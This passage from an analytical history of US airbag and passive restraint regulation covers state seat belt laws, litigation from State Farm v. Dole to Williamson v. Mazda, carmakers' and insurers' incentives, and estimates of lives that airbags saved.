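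Insurers and consumer groups favoured belt laws, but each law that met Dole's criteria brought the end of the passive restraint rule closer. So they lobbied for belt laws that would not meet the criteria. Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council said openly that his organisation would seek wording to make clear that a law was not meant to overturn the federal rule.

This was easy because a law had to meet every criterion and state legislators were compromising between two lobbies anyway. New York set a maximum fine of $50 but no minimum. New Jersey capped its fine at $20, five dollars too low. Illinois barred courts from reducing the damages of people who had not worn belts. Massachusetts required automatic protection in all cars sold there if the federal requirement disappeared. California did the same and added what lobbyists called a poison pill, which would revoke the state's belt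 law immediately if the department counted that law towards cancellation. A lawyer at State Farm's law firm told Albaum that the firm had brought the poison pill into the negotiations.

The department refused to say which laws counted. Burnley said later that he and Dole were dismayed by the tactic, because the criteria were meant to produce laws that police could enforce. There's no clear evidence whether Dole hoped enough states would pass qualifying seat belt laws to cancel the mandate.

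By March 1987, state seat belt laws covered about 70 percent of the population, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, which was more than the two thirds needed to cancel the automatic restraint requirement. If all those laws had met the federal criteria, the requirement would have ended in its first year.

The tactic had a drawback. By the end of 1986, only 8 of the 25 states with belt laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and IIHS found higher belt use in those 8. Dole's criteria did not require this power, though, so the laws the carmakers preferred might have lacked it too. Still, belt use among drivers in NHTSA's survey of 19 cities rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987. The carmakers' campaign to avoid passive restraints helped bring about this rise in American belt use, the largest up to that time.

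### State Farm v. Dole

State Farm, other insurers and the state of New York asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the cancellation clause. They argued that Dole had no power to hand a federal safety decision to the states, and that she had not seriously considered having both belt laws and passive restraints.

In *State Farm v. Dole* (1986), the D.C. Circuit refused to rule on the clause. Judge Kenneth Starr held that the dispute was not "ripe", meaning that it concerned something that might never happen. Twenty states with 60 percent of the population had passed belt laws by then, and apparently none met the criteria. If cancellation looked imminent, the insurers could return to court. They had lost the case, but the president of IIHS declared that the passive restraint rule would now stand.

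The court did decide a separate challenge from New York, which argued that Dole should have required airbags, belts that people could not detach, or both. Starr found Dole's reasons for not doing so adequate. She had estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace, and she thought people would accept them more readily if they had an alternative. Surveys suggested that 10 to 20 percent of people might cut a belt they could not detach.

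Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the 1982 decision against the rescission, dissented. He pointed out that if more than 20 percent of people unhooked detachable belts, non-detachable belts would protect more people, even after some owners had cut them. He also thought it "almost silly" to worry about the cost of replacing an airbag, since the old one would often have just saved the person who needed a new one. He argued that the department had never shown why belt laws made passive restraints unnecessary.

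The Department of Justice had a good reply to Mikva's point about cut belts, which was that someone who unhooks a belt can hook it up again, but a cut belt stays cut for every later owner. Since a typical car has two or three owners, up to half of cars could lose their belts over ten years. Mikva's last argument was his strongest, and neither the court nor the department really answered it. New York appealed, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

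### Mercedes-Benz and the government's Tempos

A few Americans could buy an airbag before any of this took effect. Raymond Peck had visited Mercedes-Benz soon after rescinding the rule in 1981 to ask it to sell airbags in the United States even though no rule required them. The company agreed in January 1983 and began with some of its 1984 models. It called the airbag a "supplemental restraint system" to make clear that drivers should still wear their belts, and other carmakers copied the phrase. The airbag soon sold out as an option, and the company made it standard on all its cars for the 1986 model year.

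Mercedes buyers were not typical. They were rich, and the company's surveys found that 53 percent of them wore seat belts at least sometimes, at a time when about 12.5 percent of Americans were wearing one on any given trip. Their purchases showed that some people would pay for an airbag, but not that ordinary car buyers would.

Peck also called the American companies. General Motors and Chrysler were not interested, but Ford was still paying for a mothballed pilot plant that could make airbags. Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, worked out a plan with Peck for the government to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver's airbags for its own fleet. When officials announced the plan in April 1983, they didn't mention that a supplier was already waiting. Ford delivered Tempos in the 1985 model year for about $7,000 each. NHTSA also paid for kits to put airbags in up to 500 police cars.

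These numbers were tiny for an industry that sold roughly ten million cars a year, but they kept airbag suppliers in business and let NHTSA study crashes of ordinary cars equipped with airbags.

Ford then offered the driver's airbag to the public as an $830 option on the 1986 Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz. IIHS expected 5 percent of buyers, or about 17,500, to take it. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749. Customers had to order the car specially, and dealers seemed to dislike it. Ford's chief executive, Donald Petersen, wrote to all the dealers asking for their support, and in May the company temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295.

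In a national survey for NHTSA in early 1986, more than 90 percent of people had heard of airbags and most thought well of them, but only a third said they would pay the price of a car cassette stereo for one. That price was close to the department's estimate of what an airbag would cost if produced in large volumes, and far below what Ford was charging.

### Ford's bargain over the passenger side

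Carmakers had to start complying in September 1986 whatever the state legislatures did, and most of them chose automatic belts. Drivers wore these much more than NHTSA had predicted in 1981. In its 1987 survey, 77 percent of drivers with non-motorized three-point automatic belts were wearing them, as were 99 percent of those with motorized belts that could not be disconnected. People who buy new cars may be more willing to wear belts than most drivers, and use fell somewhat by 1991. But Peck's case for rescission had depended on belt use staying below 24 percent.

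Even so, 60 percent of people in the 1986 survey said they would rather have a manual belt than an automatic one. Ford preferred airbags in the long run but had not solved the problem of out-of-position children on the passenger side. In August 1985 NHTSA had granted Ford's request to count a car with a driver's airbag and a manual passenger belt as one complying car during the phase-in. That concession would expire in September 1989, when every car had to comply.

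In June 1986 Ford asked for an extension. It said it didn't have enough engineers to develop passenger airbags while also designing automatic restraints for every model, and that without more time it would have to rely on automatic belts. If NHTSA agreed, Ford would "in all likelihood" put driver's airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year.

Diane Steed, who had replaced Peck at NHTSA, suggested that Ford first talk to IIHS. The institute's board, on which Albaum sat, decided to back the request but wanted a four-year limit. The consumer advocates Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow opposed it. They believed Ford had the resources to do both jobs and was exaggerating the difficulty of the passenger side to save money.

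NHTSA granted the extension in March 1987, until 1 September 1993. The concession left many front passengers with only a manual belt for up to four more years. But by the Department of Transportation's count, about three quarters of the people who died in front seats were drivers, and in return for the extension Ford spoke of building nearly a million airbag cars a year, and General Motors half a million in the 1990 model year. Claybrook and Ditlow had good reason to distrust such promises, because little had come of earlier ones. But the out-of-position problem was real, and this time the companies did build the cars.

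### Chrysler's reversal

In May 1988 Lee Iacocca, the head of Chrysler, announced that the company would make driver's airbags standard equipment, which no other American carmaker had committed to do. Iacocca had complained to Nixon about the cost of airbags in 1971, when he was president of Ford, and had repeated his opposition in a best-selling autobiography. Chrysler used the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" in full-page newspaper advertisements.

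Iacocca also faced a deadline. From September 1989, sixteen months after his announcement, every car Chrysler sold would need some kind of automatic protection, and thanks to Ford's petition a driver's airbag was enough. He had to spend money on restraints anyway, and airbags were the kind he could advertise. A month after his announcement, Ford said it would make driver and front-passenger airbags standard in the 1989 Lincoln Continental, and airbags standard in 11 of its lines the following year.

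The deadline for cancelling the rule passed on 1 April 1989 with too few qualifying state laws, and hardly anyone outside the interest groups noticed. Airbags spread quickly after that:

| Model year | Driver's airbag | Both front airbags |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | More than 500,000 cars | Very few |
| 1990 | 2.3 million cars (27%) | 149,000 cars (about 2%) |
| 1994 | 91% of car models | 63% of car models |
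| 1995 | Almost all cars | 90% of cars |

The 1994 figures are for models on offer, not cars sold, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The share of all cars on the road with airbags rose much more slowly. In mid-1995, only 27 percent of passenger vehicles in use had a driver's airbag, and 7 percent had a passenger airbag.

News stories did much to create the demand. On 12 March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away, though only one wore a seat belt. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. Helen Petrauskas, who handled safety regulation at Ford, thought stories like this did more to sell airbags than anything the companies did.

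When IIHS polled car dealers around Washington the following month, more than half said airbags were the safety feature their customers cared about most. In its national survey of people planning to buy a new car in March 1992, 67 percent called a driver's airbag very important and 54 percent said the same of a passenger's. IIHS wanted airbags to succeed, and people can call a feature important without being willing to pay for it. But carmakers were behaving as if buyers did want airbags. By the 1994 model year, *The Wall Street Journal* was reporting that General Motors was at a disadvantage because 44 percent of its car lines lacked dual airbags, compared with 25 percent at Ford and Chrysler.

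### Congress names the device

Until 1991 no federal rule required airbags. Dole had declined to require them, partly because of cost and public opinion, and partly because she feared that requiring one device would discourage companies from inventing a better one. Her department also doubted that it had the power to require a specific device under an Act written in terms of performance.

Dole's rule covered only cars, although Americans were buying about five million light trucks a year. In March 1991 NHTSA extended the requirement for automatic protection to these trucks, starting with 20 percent of 1995 models and covering all new ones by 1998. Carmakers could again meet the requirement with automatic belts, including detachable ones.

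Four senators thought that wasn't good enough and had already introduced a bill to require airbags in cars and light trucks. One of them was Brock Adams, who had issued the 1977 rule as Secretary of Transportation. Another was John Danforth, who had tried in 1981 to give carmakers a $300 tax credit for each car with airbags and to tax cars without them.

The bill provoked little debate. The carmakers' trade association did not object to its aim, but argued that Congress should set a performance standard instead of requiring a particular technology. It also asked for more time, which it got. The head of NHTSA shared some of these concerns, but the Bush administration did not oppose the bill. The bill became part of the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act (ISTEA), a large transport funding law that President Bush signed on 18 December 1991.

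NHTSA wrote the requirement into Standard 208 in September 1993. Carmakers could no longer choose which device would protect the people in the two outer front seats. They had to install an airbag and a manual lap and shoulder belt, and they still had to show in a crash test that the airbag met the injury limits.

Almost every 1995 car already had a driver's airbag, more than a year before the first deadline in September 1996. For cars, the law mostly required what carmakers were already doing, though it ruled out any return to automatic belts. The law required more change in light trucks. In the 1995 model year, 85 percent had a driver's airbag but only 18 percent had one for the passenger, and carmakers had until September 1998 to put both in every truck.

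### Was it the rule or the market?

The government forced carmakers to install passive restraints, but it didn't require airbags specifically until millions of new cars already had them. The large carmakers had spent years asking the government to drop the passive restraint requirement, and they could meet Dole's rule with automatic belts, which were much cheaper than airbags.

Two economists, Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston, credited the market. They argued in 1995 that carmakers had been right to introduce airbags gradually, as demand grew, and they questioned how much good car safety regulation did. Albaum replies that they ignored the part regulation played in preventing airbags from being abandoned in the 1980s, when the market would not support them, and in getting carmakers to offer them. The sales figures support him on this point. Ford's airbag option sold very poorly in 1986,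 and the demand that Mannering and Winston described came only after airbags had saved people in widely reported crashes.

Europe offers the best comparison. Mercedes-Benz began selling airbags there in late 1980, and no European government required them. A decade later, airbags in Europe were still confined to expensive cars and attracted little notice, while 27 percent of new American cars had them. European buyers became interested around 1990 and 1991, when magazines began to report that airbags saved lives even among people who wore belts. In 1995 the industry expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have a driver's airbag, roughly half the American share. The comparison is imperfect because northern Europeans mostly wore their belts and so had less to gain from an airbag. Still, it suggests that buyers would eventually have wanted airbags without a rule, but considerably later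 if there had been no American experience.

The third possibility, which I find the most convincing, is that the rule changed what carmakers compared airbags with. This would be hard to see in sales figures alone. Before the rule, a carmaker compared a driver's airbag at $220 with an ordinary belt that added nothing to the price. Afterwards Ford had to compare it with motorized belts that added about $150, so the airbag cost only about $70 more. (The $220 is NHTSA's estimate for large volumes. Ford had charged $830 for its slow-selling option in 1986.) For a company using the $40 belts, the gap was still $180, so the rule alone doesn't explain why Chrysler switched. Iacocca must also have expected airbags to sell cars.

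Side airbags fit this account too. Volvo introduced them in the 1995 model year and other carmakers soon followed, although no rule required them. By then buyers knew what an airbag was, and the suppliers had factories.

On the passenger side, carmakers were also working to a legal deadline. Few cars had a passenger airbag in 1990, and they became common only around September 1993, when a driver's airbag alone was no longer enough to meet the federal rule and the airbag law had already passed. Competition mattered too, as General Motors found.

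## How much did insurers and lawsuits matter?

Insurers paid many of the medical bills of people hurt in cars, so they had a financial reason to want airbags even when buyers showed little interest. Carmakers did not normally pay those bills, but lawsuits could have given them a similar reason by making them pay for injuries that an airbag would have prevented.

### What an insurer gained from an airbag

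In 1984, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration calculated that American motorists paid about $124 a year per vehicle for injury insurance, of which about $107 went to compensation and claims handling. The agency expected front airbags in every car to cut the $124 by about $14, or $1.6 billion a year across all cars on the road in 1990.

Car buyers, not insurers, would pay for the airbags. At $320 a car, putting them in ten million new cars a year would cost $3.2 billion, about twice the savings on car insurance. Carmakers therefore had some reason to be suspicious of insurers' campaign for airbags. The insurers could still be right, because the insurance savings leave out most of the value of a life.

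An insurer could not expect to keep the savings for long, though, because competition eventually pushes premiums down when claims fall. Airbags were worth most to an insurer when claims were rising and it could not raise its premiums. That was a common problem in the 1970s, when medical prices more than doubled and state regulators sometimes froze insurance rates.

The 1982 figures show how much a premium freeze could reduce an insurer's margin. If injury costs rise by 10 percent while the premium stays at $124, the insurer's total costs go from $107 to about $118, and the amount left for sales, overheads and profit falls from $17 to about $6. A $14 saving from airbags would more than offset that drop.

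*The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) adds that insurers lobbied for passive restraints partly to improve their public image. That is plausible too, since an industry that keeps asking for higher premiums benefits from being seen to support safety.

### What a 30 percent discount was worth

Insurers that expected airbags to save them money could offer discounts to people who bought them. In 1973 Allstate offered 30 percent off medical and no-fault injury cover to buyers of General Motors' new airbag option. (No-fault cover pays for the policyholder's own injuries, whoever caused the crash.) It also advertised airbags in 1975. When Coleman negotiated his demonstration programme in 1977, Allstate, Nationwide and Volkswagen's insurance company promised buyers of the cars 30 percent off medical cover. By 1984 somewhere between 40 and 70 percent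 of car insurance policies offered a discount of up to 30 percent for some kind of automatic restraint.

These discounts saved policyholders little because they applied only to cover for injuries to people in the policyholder's own car, which was a small part of the premium. USAA, a Texas insurer, was the only company that told NHTSA the dollar value of its discount, which was 30 percent, or about $3 a year.

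| Airbag | Price | Years for a $3 discount to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's side, in large volumes | $220 | 73 |
| Full front, in large volumes | $320 | 107 |
| Ford's driver's airbag option, 1986 | $830 | 277 |

A car lasts about ten years. At the 10 percent discount rate that NHTSA used, ten years of the USAA discount were worth about $20 at the time of purchase. This small sum is consistent with Abeles's finding that the early discounts had little impact on what people bought.

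Insurers had a reason to limit the discount to this part of the premium. Liability cover pays for injuries that a policyholder causes to other people, many of whom are in other cars. If one driver buys an airbag, much of the saving on liability claims goes to the insurers of whoever might crash into that driver. An insurer's own liability claims would fall only when other companies' customers had airbags too. So a company could sincerely believe that airbags would save billions, offer its own customers a $3 discount, and lobby for a rule that covered everyone.

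Even the full insurance savings would not have covered the price of airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that front airbags would save $76 to $158 in car, health and life insurance over a car's lifetime, after subtracting the cost of insuring the airbag itself. They would cost $364, including extra fuel. Automatic belts would cost only $51 on the same basis, and lower premiums would cover that once 32 to 44 percent of people used them. A buyer who cared only about insurance bills should therefore have preferred automatic belts, if enough people wore them.

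NHTSA also had trouble getting insurers to say how much they would cut premiums. State Farm told a hearing in 1981 that it could decide only when enough airbag cars were on the road to assess the results. By the 1983 hearings it was promising that "substantial cost reductions" would reach its customers, but it gave no figure. Nationwide estimated a cut of $31 a year for all injury cover. NHTSA rejected that estimate because it dated from 1976 and assumed that airbags worked better than the agency now believed.

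Carmakers could fairly complain that insurers were confident enough to demand an airbag rule but not to promise a specific discount on premiums. State Farm's caution was still reasonable, because insurers set rates from past claims, and there had been few claims involving cars with airbags. But a discount could not persuade people to buy airbags if it came only after millions had already bought them.

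The most useful incentive came late, in 1988, when USAA offered $300 to any policyholder who bought an airbag car or leased one long-term. That was as much as its old discount would have saved them in a century. USAA also doubled the discount to 60 percent and worked with Ford and General Motors on prizes, including two-week cruises, to encourage reluctant dealers to sell optional airbags. It's hard to tell how many sales the offer added, because Ford was already planning airbags for most of its family cars.

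### Research, insurance for carmakers, and court cases

Insurers were more effective through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they funded, than when they tried to influence buyers directly. Albaum, whose history the institute supported, calls it a leading proponent of airbags. Its surveys gave officials figures that did not come from carmakers. The institute took a side, but much of its evidence was easy to check, since anyone can look into a car and see whether the driver is wearing a belt.

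Insurers also bought airbag cars for their own fleets. Allstate was one of the early buyers, and Abeles says State Farm ran some of the Mercurys that Ford built. These cars helped produce crash data when few members of the public could buy an airbag, but insurers bought far too few to create a market.

Allstate also offered not to charge carmakers more for insuring airbag cars. It was Ford's product liability insurer, so it paid if someone successfully sued over a defective Ford. Donald Schaffer, Allstate's general counsel, told a 1983 hearing that the company had promised not to raise Ford's premium if Ford built the airbag cars in Coleman's programme. Allstate had also agreed in writing to cover General Motors' airbag cars at the same price per car as the ordinary versions. Schaffer expected the airbag cars to cost less in claims because he thought airbags were more reliable than anything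 else on the car.

This is better evidence of what insurers believed than the discounts or the advertisements, because Allstate would have lost money if the bags had hurt people or failed. It also addressed one of the carmakers' stated worries. But Coleman's programme ended before Allstate had to insure any of the cars, so nobody found out whether the price was right.

Insurers contributed most by challenging the 1981 rescission in court. They had the money for a long case and had already paid for Nordhaus's economic analysis. Someone else might have sued if they had not, since consumer advocates had challenged earlier delays. Without a successful lawsuit, though, the rule would probably have stayed rescinded until a new administration or Congress restored it.

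Winning in court did not put an airbag in any car. But the insurers' lobbying over state belt laws later helped Dole's rule survive, and their institute's support for Ford's request made driver's airbags easier to build. They seem to deserve a good deal of credit for the rule and very little for persuading buyers through their premiums.

### Suits over airbags that did harm

A carmaker could be sued if an airbag failed to inflate, inflated late, or went off for no reason. It could also be sued for leaving airbags out, by someone whose injuries one would have prevented. According to Abeles, carmakers worried more about suits over malfunctioning airbags.

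They had some evidence for this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration knew of 16 accidental airbag inflations in the roughly 12,000 airbag cars of the 1970s. Five happened on the road, and most of the others happened during servicing. At the same rate, ten million cars would produce about 13,000 accidental inflations, some 4,100 of them on the road. The agency thought newer sensors would prevent the ones on the road, but a company about to sell millions of airbags could reasonably want more proof. One person wrote to the agency that occupants of General Motors' airbag cars tended "to sue in any situation" after a crash.

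NHTSA accepted that airbags would lead to some baseless suits, but it expected fewer liability claims overall, because suits over stalled engines, locked brakes or burst tyres usually follow an injury, and airbags would leave fewer people injured. This is a good argument about the total number of suits, but it is less comforting to a company's lawyers, who deal with the drivers an airbag injures and never hear of those it protects.

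The verdicts came mostly long after carmakers had adopted airbags. The Auto Channel's *Texas Jury Sends Ford $20 Million Message for Faulty Airbags* (2000) reports an award to a two-year-old girl whom an airbag had injured in a 1995 Mustang. Her lawyer, Todd Tracy, believed this was Ford's first loss in 22 airbag trials, but he had an obvious reason to make his victory sound rare, and the count leaves out settlements. Just Auto (2000) reported that in November 2000 a federal jury in Utica, New York, awarded $5.1 million to a couple who argued that their Ford's airbag had fired too late when they hit a pole.

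The two awards total about $25 million. Ford had sold many millions of cars with airbags by then, so the awards cost it at most a few dollars a car, not counting legal fees and settlements. The fear of such suits was reasonable in 1975, but these verdicts against Ford were too small to justify leaving airbags out.

### Suits over cars without airbags

Stephen Teret, who spoke for a public health association at a federal hearing in December 1983, wanted to use lawsuits to get airbags into cars after regulation had failed to. He argued that if carmakers denied the public a reasonable means of protection, people whom an airbag would have protected should be able to sue for the value of their injuries. As of July 1984, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration knew of no court that had accepted this theory.

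Ford settled one of the early cases, *Burgess v. Ford*, in 1984, and carmakers settled others later. A settlement shows that a company preferred paying to risking a trial, but it doesn't bind other courts or establish that the company was at fault. To win a verdict, a plaintiff had to show that a reasonable company would have installed an airbag when it built the car, and that the airbag would have prevented the injury. The second could be hard to prove, especially for someone who had been wearing a seat belt.

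Suing over a faulty seat belt was easier than suing over a missing airbag, because the plaintiff could point to a fault in a device that was in the car. In December 1986 a jury awarded $800,000 to the widow of a neurosurgeon who had died when his car hit a tree. She blamed slack in a General Motors belt (Los Angeles Times, *$800,000 Awarded in Death Tied to Faulty Auto Safety Belt*, 1986).

Carmakers also defended themselves against no-airbag suits by arguing preemption, the doctrine that federal law can block claims under state law. Injury suits usually rest on state law. One clause of the 1966 Act barred states from keeping different safety standards, but another preserved liability under common law. Carmakers argued that a jury verdict requiring airbags amounted to a state standard, or at least undermined the federal one.

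Trial judges disagreed about this. In *Wood v. General Motors*, a judge in Massachusetts let a suit over a car without airbags go ahead, but the First Circuit ruled in 1988 that federal law blocked it. Two trial courts in the Tenth Circuit had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and in 1989 the Tenth Circuit sided with the carmaker, following *Wood*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Geier et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2000) later listed the main appeals rulings on both sides:

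| Year | Case | Court | Did federal law block the airbag claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | *Wood v. General Motors* | First Circuit | Yes |
| 1989 | *Taylor v. General Motors* | Eleventh Circuit | Yes |
| 1990 | *Pokorny v. Ford* | Third Circuit | Yes |
| 1995 | *Tebbetts v. Ford* | New Hampshire | No |
| 1995 | *Wilson v. Pleasant* | Indiana | No |
| 1996 | *Montag v. Honda* | Tenth Circuit | Yes |
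| 1997 | *Harris v. Ford* | Ninth Circuit | Yes |
| 1997 | *Munroe v. Galati* | Arizona | No |
| 1997 | *Minton v. Honda* | Ohio | No |
| 1998 | *Drattel v. Toyota* | New York | No |

Every federal appeals court that considered the question sided with the carmakers. State rulings against them began in 1995, when almost every new car already had a driver's airbag. Those rulings could help people hurt in older cars, but they came too late to change how carmakers designed those cars.

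### Geier v. American Honda

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda for negligent design. Dole's rule required passive restraints in only 10 percent of Honda's 1987 cars, and Honda had complied by putting them in other models.

The Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four on 22 May 2000. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, held that the clause on state standards did not itself block her suit, because if it blocked every common-law claim of this kind, the clause preserving common-law liability would have little effect. But he held that ordinary preemption still applied, so a state rule had to give way if it obstructed the purpose of a federal one.

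The result therefore depended on what Dole had wanted to achieve. Geier's lawyers treated her rule as a minimum, so that more airbags sooner could only help. Breyer read it as a deliberate plan to phase in a mix of airbags, automatic belts and other devices. Dole's department had written in 1984 that a mix would let it compare devices, give companies time to solve the airbag's safety and cost problems, and make a public backlash less likely. A legal duty to put airbags in every 1987 Accord would have conflicted with that plan. Breyer also gave some weight to the department's view that suits like Geier's would interfere with the plan.

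Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that letting juries decide whether a 1987 car needed an airbag would not frustrate Dole's objectives "one whit". He complained that the majority had found a ban on lawsuits in the commentary and history of a temporary rule, when neither Congress nor the department had written one. He also noted that Geier might well have lost before a jury.

Dole's rule gave extra credit for airbags and set no limit on how many a company could install. Breyer replied that a limit would have been pointless, because the danger was that carmakers would install too few. That was true, but it weakens his argument, because a few successful lawsuits would have pushed carmakers towards more airbags, as Dole wanted. Stevens also pointed to Dole's answer to the objection that companies would choose the cheapest device. She had said that competition, pride and "potential liability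 for any deficient systems" would prevent it.

Breyer's argument about timing was stronger. A company can't be free to leave passive restraints out of 90 percent of its cars and also have a legal duty to put airbags in all of them. Breyer noted that courts deciding preemption cases usually assume that people will obey the state rule, though a company could in theory pay damages and carry on as before.

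### Williamson v. Mazda

After *Geier*, carmakers could argue that any federal rule offering a choice protected them from suits over the option they chose. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Williamson v. Mazda* in February 2011.

Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 crash in a middle seat of her family's 1993 Mazda minivan. Her seat had only a lap belt, and her body folded over it. Her husband and daughter, who had lap and shoulder belts, survived. Federal rules let Mazda choose either kind of belt for her seat, and the California courts threw out the family's suit because of *Geier*.

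All eight justices who took part agreed to revive it. Breyer again wrote the main opinion. ABA Journal's *Tort Suits Citing Car Lap Belts Not Pre-empted by Federal Regs* explains that he held that giving carmakers a choice had not been a significant objective of the belt rule. He conceded that the two rules had somewhat similar histories. But he also saw differences, The New York Times reported: regulators had not worried about whether the public would accept lap and shoulder belts, and they were convinced that such belts would make people safer. They had allowed the cheaper belt mainly because of cost, and Breyer did not think that was enough to show that they wanted to prevent lawsuits.

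National Law Journal's *High court allows state suits in seat belt cases* reports that the government also told the Court its rule did not block the suit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to reject what she called an "overreading of *Geier*" by other courts. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* described preemption as "trimmed" in its headline, which seems right. A company that picks the cheaper of two permitted devices can still face a jury, unless regulators wanted a mix of devices across companies for a reason that a lawsuit would defeat.

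### Did the threat of suits work before the verdicts?

*Geier* came almost three years after airbags became compulsory in all new cars, and *Williamson* came more than a decade after that, so neither could have influenced the decision to install them. The federal rulings from 1988 onwards mostly reduced the pressure on carmakers, yet airbags spread fastest in the years just after those rulings. Given this timing, court victories over missing airbags can't explain much of the spread.

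But companies worry about lawsuits before courts decide them. Between 1984, when Ford settled *Burgess*, and late 1988, when the First Circuit ruled in *Wood*, nobody knew how appeals courts would treat these suits. In those years Ford planned large numbers of driver's airbags, and Chrysler announced that it would make them standard. A company lawyer in 1986 could easily have advised that each new car without an airbag could lead to a lawsuit.

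NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the threat of lawsuits had to be to make carmakers install airbags. The agency estimated that driver's airbags in every car would prevent 2,680 to 6,250 deaths a year if nobody wore belts. At $220 each, airbags for ten million new cars would cost $2.2 billion, or roughly $350,000 to $820,000 for each death prevented. Carmakers would save money by installing airbags if they otherwise had to pay more than that for each of those deaths. If only one family in 20 sued and won, the average award would have to be about $7 million to $16 million. Counting serious injuries would lower these figures considerably, since survivors like Geier could sue too. Carmakers could also pass much of the cost of an airbag on to buyers.

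The threat of lawsuits could also discourage a company from being the first to sell airbags. Selling them in one model would help a plaintiff prove that the company could have put them in another, and it would not reduce the risk from the millions of older cars already on the road.

The strongest evidence against the liability theory is how differently companies behaved under the same law. In the 1990 model year, American carmakers put airbags in a third of the cars they sold in the United States, while Japanese carmakers put them in 6 percent, according to Abeles. Most Japanese companies met the federal rule with automatic belts, though they faced the same juries. Two years later they had overtaken the Americans, with airbags in 54 percent of their cars against 49.5 percent. Over those two years buyers had become much keener on airbags, while the appeals courts had not become more hostile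 to carmakers. The industry people Abeles interviewed all thought regulation came first and consumer demand second.

Lawsuits may have had more influence on how carmakers treated airbags they had already sold. The lawyer in the Utica case said a Ford official had testified that the company received about 13 similar complaints about late airbags. According to Just Auto's report of the lawyer's account, Ford had not investigated them because nobody had sued.

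## What did airbags achieve, and whom did they harm?

In 1976 William Coleman's department estimated that airbags in every car would save about 12,000 lives a year if 20 percent of people also wore lap belts. The next year, officials under Brock Adams estimated 9,000. By 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration expected 3,780 to 8,630 lives saved a year, assuming nobody wore a belt.

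According to *Airbags*, Mueller's overview for IIHS, the agency's newest estimate is that frontal airbags saved 4,330 lives in 2019 and 70,059 in all through the end of that year. The 2019 figure is about a third of Coleman's forecast and half of Adams's. It falls near the bottom of the 1984 range, and this comparison slightly overstates how well airbags did, because the 1984 forecast covered only cars and the newer estimates include light trucks.

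Airbags still saved many lives. NHTSA estimates that all federal vehicle safety standards together prevented about 40,000 deaths in 2019. Airbags accounted for roughly one in nine of those.

### Why the forecasts were too high

Most of the gap comes from seat belts. According to the agency's figures in Mueller's overview, an airbag alone cuts the risk of death in a frontal crash by 34 percent, a lap and shoulder belt alone by 50 percent, and the two together by 61 percent. Of 100 people who would die in frontal crashes with no protection, airbags would therefore save 34 if nobody wore a belt, but only 11 beyond the 50 saved by belts if everybody did.

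| Share of these 100 people wearing belts | Lives the airbag adds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34 |
| 12.5% (the national rate assumed in 1984) | 31 |
| 70% | 18 |
| 91% (the national rate in 2025) | 13 |

The 70 percent row is probably the closest to current conditions, because people who don't wear belts have more than their share of serious crashes. In 2024, 39.7 percent of the adults who died in front seats in daytime were unbelted, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). For every 40 people who died unbelted, then, about 60 died belted. If belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, those 60 were among about 110 belted people who would have died without a belt, so about 73 percent of people in potentially fatal daytime crashes were belted. The National Safety Council gives a higher unbelted share of deaths, 48.4 percent, which implies that about 66 percent were belted.

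The airbag's contribution is more than 40 percent smaller in the third row than in the second. If Adams's officials assumed belt use about as low as in 1984, this difference alone would reduce their figure of 9,000 to about 5,200.

But officials also overestimated the airbag itself. In 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration assumed that an airbag would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 20 to 40 percent across all crashes. Once enough cars had airbags to measure the effect, the agency found that drivers' risk fell by 31 percent in purely frontal crashes but only 11 percent in all crashes, according to its January 2010 review, *Special Crash Investigations*. An airbag in the steering wheel does little in a side impact or a rollover. The 11 percent is an average over belted and unbelted drivers, but the figure for unbelted drivers alone can't be much higher. Scaling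 the 34 percent above by the same ratio, 11 to 31, gives about 12 percent, well below the 1984 range.

The agency's 1984 guess about belted people was much more accurate. It expected an airbag to add about 5 percentage points of protection to a lap and shoulder belt, and the same scaling gives about 4.

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, calculated that deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. But Americans drove four times as many miles in 2012 as in 1960. Without that extra driving, the number of lives airbags saved would have been even further below the forecasts.

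### How Americans came to wear belts

Belt use had already tripled in NHTSA's city surveys between 1984 and 1987, as states passed the belt laws that carmakers wanted. The first nationally representative survey found 58 percent belt use in 1994, according to *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey* by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, though NHTSA's 2010 review gives 68 percent for that year. The rate reached 84 percent in 2009 and 91.3 percent in 2025, and has hardly changed since 2022.

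Enforcement explains some of the later rise in belt use. In 1994 only nine states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt; by May 2025, 35 did. NHTSA found that such a law raised a state's belt use by about 8 percent. The remaining gap was small in 2025, when belt use was 91.9 percent in states with these laws and 88.7 percent elsewhere. Among vehicle types, belt use was lowest in pickup trucks, at 85.6 percent.

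Belts now save far more people than airbags do. NHTSA credits belts with saving 14,955 lives in 2017, more than three times the airbag figure for 2019. The carmakers who argued in the 1970s that belts were the better device were right, as long as people wore them. But that didn't justify leaving out airbags, and airbag advocates were also wrong to dismiss belts. Albaum observes that people saw the two as alternatives for most of the dispute and only later as parts of one system.

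### Children and short drivers

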